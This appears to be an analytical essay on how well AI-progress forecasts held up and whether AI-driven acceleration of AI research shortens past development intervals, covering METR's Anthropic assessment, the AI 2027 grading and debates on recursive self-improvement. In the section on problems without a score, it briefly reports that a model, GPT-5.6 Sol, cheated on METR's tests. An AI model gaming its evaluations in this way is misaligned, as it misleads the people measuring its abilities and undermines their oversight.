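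The reader had a point. If AI's time horizon had doubled every 170 days from METR's revised figure for GPT-5, it would have reached a 40-hour work week in March 2027. GPT-6 Astra got there about half a year earlier, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Greenblatt was right that the biggest leap he had considered hadn't happened, but he took this as a sign that progress over the next two years would be slower than it has been so far. His forecasts for 2029 and 2033 can't be checked yet.

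### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median date was about 2054, thirty years away, which fits Platt's law.

In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, AI solved a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. It solved hundreds of other open problems in October and the Riemann hypothesis, a second Millennium problem, in November. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, predicts that people will remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed.

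Mathematicians were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one of October's results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that AI had solved two almost unrelated problems using one of his favorite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another.

Few forecasters did much better than the researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and thought there might be a big gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict what happened, in a July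 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

The researchers' median of 2054 still left some chance of 2026. With a constant hazard rate, an even chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance within the first 21 months, and events with a 4% chance do happen. It is harder to attribute two Millennium problems and hundreds of other results to luck. But these aren't hundreds of separate forecasting failures, because an AI that can solve one such problem can probably solve many.

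### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario for the next few years in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They gave figures for many of the steps so that people could check them later. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Both can be true if, for example, 2027 has a 20% chance and the years after it have smaller chances that add up to more than half.

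*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of actual AI progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If AI takes eight months to do what the scenario has it do in six, the pace is 75%. The paper estimates a pace of about 65% for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more data had come in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

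These figures depend a lot on the authors' averaging method. Seven of their fifteen numerical predictions for 2025 were about compute, so they averaged within categories first to stop compute from dominating. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75% instead of 65%. The result for a single measure can also depend on which version of the forecast it is compared with. The time horizon at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

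Some predictions in AI 2027 were clearly too fast, and others were too slow. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model got 74.5%. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario at that date.

The scenario was also less accurate about politics and society than about technology. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but this doesn't seem to have happened. The leading company in the scenario is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while in early 2026 the authors estimated the real lead at two months or less. They consider public attention their biggest error, because the results of the poll they chose to measure it barely changed.

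Forecasters rarely check their own work this thoroughly, and these forecasters published a spreadsheet with every prediction. But they also chose the measures and how to combine them, and someone who disliked the scenario could have chosen differently.

The forecasters' dates have moved later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, around the time Greenblatt also became less confident in early dates. Then coding agents improved faster than expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

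The forecasts moved again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's report on Anthropic, that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are now changing their forecasts too quickly in response to that report.

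### Forecasts that were too fast

Several famous predictions look much worse than any of these. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven well-known ones, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only one had come true:

- **Geoffrey Hinton** said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and there is now a shortage.
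- **Dario Amodei** predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- **Sam Altman** predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- **Elon Musk** predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- **Eliezer Yudkowsky** bet that AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did reach that standard.

The ledger's editors choose the most prominent predictions, and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Counting hits and misses also ignores how confident people were. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a chance of "at least 16%", and Paul Christiano, who was betting against him, gave it 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but he hadn't said a gold medal was likely.

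The errors in the forecasts about code and agents fit Todd's rule that company leaders are early by up to a year, but Hinton's and Musk's errors don't. Hinton was partly wrong about the demand for radiologists rather than about AI. A program can read scans very well without replacing radiologists, who also do other work and have more scans to read every year.

One forecast can soon be tested more precisely. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields. AI arguably meets that standard in mathematics, but the definition also covers fields such as biology and engineering.

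Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and Todd found that they were right. He had written in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Public concern grew less than forecasters expected. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

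Forecasters had made similar errors before. Open Philanthropy analyzed earlier predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

Revenue is an exception, an economic measure that forecasters underestimated. Epoch AI found that many survey respondents had expected it to double or triple in 2025, but it grew almost fivefold. Todd may have overcorrected. His median forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which looked too high by October.

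### Trend lines, reference classes and experts

Extending recent trend lines produced the most accurate forecasts over these two years. Many respondents to AI Digest's survey simply did this. Kokotajlo and colleagues also relied on trends, and their scenario was more accurate than most forecasts. Todd's forecasts improved at the end of 2025, after he switched to the faster trend and the right scale.

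Most of the errors came from the choice of which years to extrapolate from. Trends were also less useful for mathematics. A forecaster could have extended the FrontierMath trend to nearly 100% without concluding that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a different kind of problem.

Forecasts based on reference classes are harder to judge because they rarely cover the next year or two. Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 won't be resolved until then unless AGI comes first. The parts of these forecasts that people can already check have done badly. The past rate at which mathematicians resolved conjectures was no guide to 2026, and Cotra's biological anchors forecast used a rate of algorithmic progress that was far too low.

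Experts have mostly given late dates in surveys, then earlier ones when surveyed again. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. Their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. That 69-year gap is very long, even if companies are slow to adopt machines that can do everything better, and it suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the questions through.

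Experts also remain cautious about the longer term. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had nine months earlier. Assuming AI will beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected it to do so in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panelists answered before the autumn's results in mathematics.

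A question's wording can mislead readers as well as respondents. One of the panel's early questions asked members to predict what other members would later say about the pace of progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities. The institute corrected this after complaints, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

### How much can so short a record show?

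In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute had all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They considered this agreement a stronger signal than any one method would give. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the methods aren't really independent. Forecasters all saw the same models come out, and many read one another's work.

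Sarma and colleagues also warned that too few forecasts have been settled to tell whose probabilities to trust. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 10% chance, and four happen instead of the expected two. The forecaster may have been too cautious, and the true chance may have been 20%. But even if 10% was right for every event, four or more would happen about one time in eight.

AI forecasts need an even longer record than this, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Todd's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro had much the same cause, which was that reasoning models kept improving quickly. If progress had slowed in 2026, the same people would have overestimated it, and the most cautious forecasters would now look the most skilled. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. It has graded 59 of its predictions since 2018, and 53% came true.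 But a hit rate depends on how daring the predictions were, so it can't easily be compared with anyone else's.

Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test the most influential forecasting models against what actually happens, as is done with climate models. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what evidence should change people's minds. For example, people who expect AGI late should reconsider their assumptions if AI can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

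Of the settled forecasts above, only Musk's was about AGI, and predicting benchmarks accurately may not help much with predicting AGI. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 were no better at predicting the 2025 results than people who expected it later. A disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil shows why. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 when Erdil was arguing that it was decades away. They mainly disagreed about how well a high benchmark score indicates an AI's ability to do real work, so they could have agreed on every score in the table and still kept their AGI dates.

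## Do past intervals still apply when AI does AI research?

A past interval is a good guide to a future one only if researchers make progress at about the same pace in both. People did nearly all the AI research in the seven years between GPT-1 and GPT-5. By late 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of AI research, so the same amount of progress might take much less than seven years.

To convert between the two, let an old-pace year be the progress researchers used to make in twelve months. At a steady doubled pace, seven old-pace years take 3.5 calendar years. If the pace starts at the old level and doubles every year, the progress after *T* years is

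(2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1) / ln 2

The first year then produces as much progress as 1.4 years at the old pace, and the second produces as much as 2.9 years. Setting the formula equal to 7 gives 2<sup>*T*</sup> = 5.85, so *T* is about 2.5 years.

| Pace of research | Time for seven old-pace years | Finished, counting from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the old pace | 14 years | End of 2040 |
| The old pace | 7 years | End of 2033 |
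| Twice the old pace | 3.5 years | Mid-2030 |
| Starts at the old pace and doubles every year | 2.5 years | Mid-2029 |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every year | 1.8 years | Autumn 2028 |

A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast research is going now and whether it is still speeding up.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it didn't try the unreleased models itself.

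Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and a program or a language model can grade the result. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by this measure, the company made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

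METR gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The same problem of scale makes it hard to compare model generations. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Progress that would take seven years at the old pace takes 5.4 years at a steady 1.3 times that pace and 2.3 years at three times.

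METR also looked for the cause and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI was contributing.

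Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR's conclusion surprised well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### A single jump or a rising pace?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short LessWrong comments begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from training its models to reason rather than from coding agents. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began this kind of training. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until a year later, but they did so by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

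METR's figures give this idea some support. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make its later speedup look larger.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining points fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's data rule out a jump with no lasting change in pace, but they don't rule out a jump followed by faster progress.

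These explanations lead to different forecasts. If a new training method doubled the pace once and it stayed there, progress that would have taken seven years at the old pace would take about 3.5. If the speedup comes from AI doing the research, each better model could raise the pace again, and the same progress could take 1.8 years or less. METR favors AI as the explanation for the current pace, but its reasons are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

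### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Both companies had published figures in September on their own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

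Over the summer, agent use by the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the growth rate for all its researchers. But agent use is an input to research. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the 3.1 figure counts how long agents run, including on work that leads nowhere. OpenAI said that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these numbers. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

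Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, separates inputs such as agent use from outputs such as experiments, lines of code and scores on a capability index. Only the capability scores measure something close to the progress between two model generations, because a researcher can run ten times as many experiments and learn little from most of them.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research AI does, using a scale from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works entirely by itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people did each task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model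 then assigned the levels.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

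That is a lot to infer from six months of growth. AI probably took over the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones may take longer. The evidence is also weaker because Claude graded its own contribution. METR, which had access to much more than these figures, understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" there.

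### How much faster must researchers work?

If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

Suppose more compute and better algorithms each used to add one unit of growth in effective compute a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra estimates two to three times, partly because the size of the speedup is uncertain.

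Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' work and the compute for testing their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. If the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of progress on algorithms takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster. She means that each researcher works as if they had ten working days in each calendar day. That is more than a team of ten would get done, since teams waste a lot of time coordinating.

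Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. Brinsa notes that METR considered this very loose evidence, and people are often bad at judging their own productivity. Cotra's ten is derived from METR's two, so it isn't a second measurement. As recently as April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rated even a fourfold gain of this kind as very unlikely.

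The calculation matters for forecasts because what drove progress differs between intervals. The growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came mostly from compute, which METR found was not growing any faster than before. Finding a new learning algorithm depends mostly on research, which may now be two or three times as fast, or nearly ten times as fast for any part that needs only thought and programming.

### Mathematics as a preview

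On 13 November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to then do so much research so quickly that it will soon equal the best human experts in every field.

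The autumn's results in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. Two years later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes this to AI's persistence and its superhuman ability to connect ideas from different fields, and he thinks the same strengths are useful in AI research.

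He argues that AI research may suit these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof that teaches them nothing new may be of little interest. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can find out by running an experiment. Testing thousands of possible changes could therefore be very valuable to the company, even though it would be a strange way to do mathematics.

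Patel gives the transformer as a historical example. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has told him that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because several of them already knew that attention made it easier to train on many chips at once and to connect distant parts of a text. If an AI had tried the right combination then, the transformer would have come 32 months after AlexNet instead of 56. By this argument, past intervals partly measure how long people took to notice that they already had the ideas they needed.

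Patel expects AI to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year. Those models came out six and a quarter years apart, so research would have to go more than six times as fast as its average over that period. METR's estimate of the speedup for October 2026 was about two times. If the pace doubled every year from there, 2028 would be roughly the first calendar year with that much progress. Patel's date therefore requires the pace to keep rising well beyond anything METR measured, though it doesn't have to jump all at once.

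### What became of the objection about learning

In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job the way a person does. He hasn't concluded that models can do this yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that poor learning makes models less productive, and he adds that GPT-6 still can't be his video editor.

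He used to think researchers had to solve continual learning before AI could replace skilled workers. He now thinks AI can become excellent at AI research without it, because so much of that research has results a program can check. These AIs would then build systems that learn as people do. In his debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo similarly expects weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated the research.

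This position is consistent, but it requires Patel to expect AI to solve continual learning by 2030, two years before the date he gave even odds in 2025. By his own account, a system as good as the best experts in every field would have to learn on the job. He must also believe that AI can make progress on continual learning by running many quick experiments.

Some tests of learning are quick. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which people do much faster than current models. Testing learning on a real job takes longer. Researchers can't find out in a week whether an AI video editor is still improving after six months, no matter how fast they think. They would have to rely on shorter tests and hope that a method that does well on them also works over months.

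### Problems without a score

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who accepts that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof but sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions" or discover important new fields. Proving a conjecture is a well-defined task, unlike inventing group theory, because someone has already decided what to prove.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without this ability, so perhaps AI research won't need it either. The reply is strongest for improvements to existing models, where the question is mostly still whether a change makes training work better. It is weaker for anyone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm. Researchers worked on neural networks for decades before the results looked good, and an AI that kept only what raised its score would probably have abandoned them. Patel could point again to the transformer, which changed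 the field by recombining known ideas. Much of the disagreement is about whether the next big idea will be more like the transformer or more like neural networks.

Cindy Wu, a reader of his essay, objected that most of the work of making AGI is choosing the score. Researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that the AI can't raise by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests shows that this problem is real.

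Patel answered that AI researchers already have good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. He also argued that AI researchers can improve training data without being experts in every subject. He paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did, and it came mainly from improved filtering and text written by models. Both are ordinary work for AI researchers. But the study concerns pre-training, so it is weaker evidence about the long, messy tasks Wu had in mind.

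In September, Patel had asked three researchers why the world might still not have superintelligence in 2036. Their answers are in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Beren Millidge of the company Zyphra imagined AI that excelled at anything people turned into a benchmark or a training exercise but never did as well in the real world. He thought this unlikely because training already generalizes to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected people to keep running into whatever the models did worst, such as judging results or checking their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make the person a hundred times as productive. He said that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after a month or so.

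### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the feedback loop

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo agree on much of this but disagree about how much AIs doing research could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. In their debate, Erdil calls the crucial idea a software-only singularity, in which better AI would find better algorithms, which would make the same chips produce still better AI. This loop would continue for many orders of magnitude. In Erdil's example, it produces ten years of progress in six months. At that rate, seven years of progress at the old pace would take about four months.

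Whether such a loop keeps speeding up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in eight months and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months and so on, which never add up to more than 16 months, although in practice some physical limit would stop the process first. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last because the remaining ideas are harder to find, the doublings take 8, 10 and 12.5 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

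Waiting for experiments could produce the slower pattern. Suppose seven years of past research consisted of four years of thinking and programming and three years of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the same work takes 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 years, or about half as long. Making them a thousand times as fast saves less than five more months. To go much faster, AI would have to choose better experiments, learn the same things from smaller ones or get more chips.

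Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding Anthropic back. This is evidence against progress stalling soon. But a doubled pace doesn't show what would happen at ten or twenty times the old pace, when experiments would take up nearly all of the remaining time.

Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give the runaway loop a high probability, so he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%. Kokotajlo, who puts it above 50%, thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, unless the companies slow down. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

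Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040. If research stayed at twice the old pace until then, the world would make as much progress as it would have made in 27 or 28 years at the old pace. Someone with that forecast must think either that full automation is a very long way off by past standards or that the current pace won't last. One reason the pace might slow is that money, electricity and chips are expected to hit limits around 2030. Companies could also slow down deliberately, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry to do in September.

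The two forecasters also made predictions that people can check soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. An AI could beat a game without learning it as quickly as a person does, so Patel's question about learning would remain open even if Erdil's predictions all came true.

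### Counting something other than years

If the pace of research keeps changing, forecasters should measure past intervals in whatever drove the progress, which for the gap between two model generations is mostly effective compute. At Todd's figure of twelvefold growth a year, another increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take just over five years. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year, and the same increase would take about two and a half years.

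Effective compute is hard to measure, though, and it doesn't help much to predict when someone will find a new approach. Research effort is a better unit for that, as in the version of Davidson's model that counts research instead of years. The adjustment is large even if AI does not help with the research. If research grows as fast as the number of AI papers did, the field does 2.6 times as much research in 2026 as it did in 2017, the year of the transformer.

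AI makes research effort much harder to measure. In November, OpenAI's research organization was getting about eight days of agent work for each day of human work. If an agent's day is worth a tenth of a person's, total effort is 1.8 times what the people would manage alone, and work that would take them seven years takes almost four. If it is worth as much as a person's, total effort is nine times as large, and the same work takes about nine months. Nobody knows how much an agent's day is worth, and the answer probably differs between writing code, where agents are very good, and deciding what to try next.

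Even nine times the effort may not bring nine times the progress, since ideas get harder to find and experiments still take time. Forecasters can allow for this by dividing a past interval into parts and adjusting each separately. They can shorten the programming a great deal and the search for ideas by a more uncertain amount, while leaving a six-month trial at six months. To do this, they would have to estimate how much of the interval each part took, which the dates of old papers and model releases don't show.
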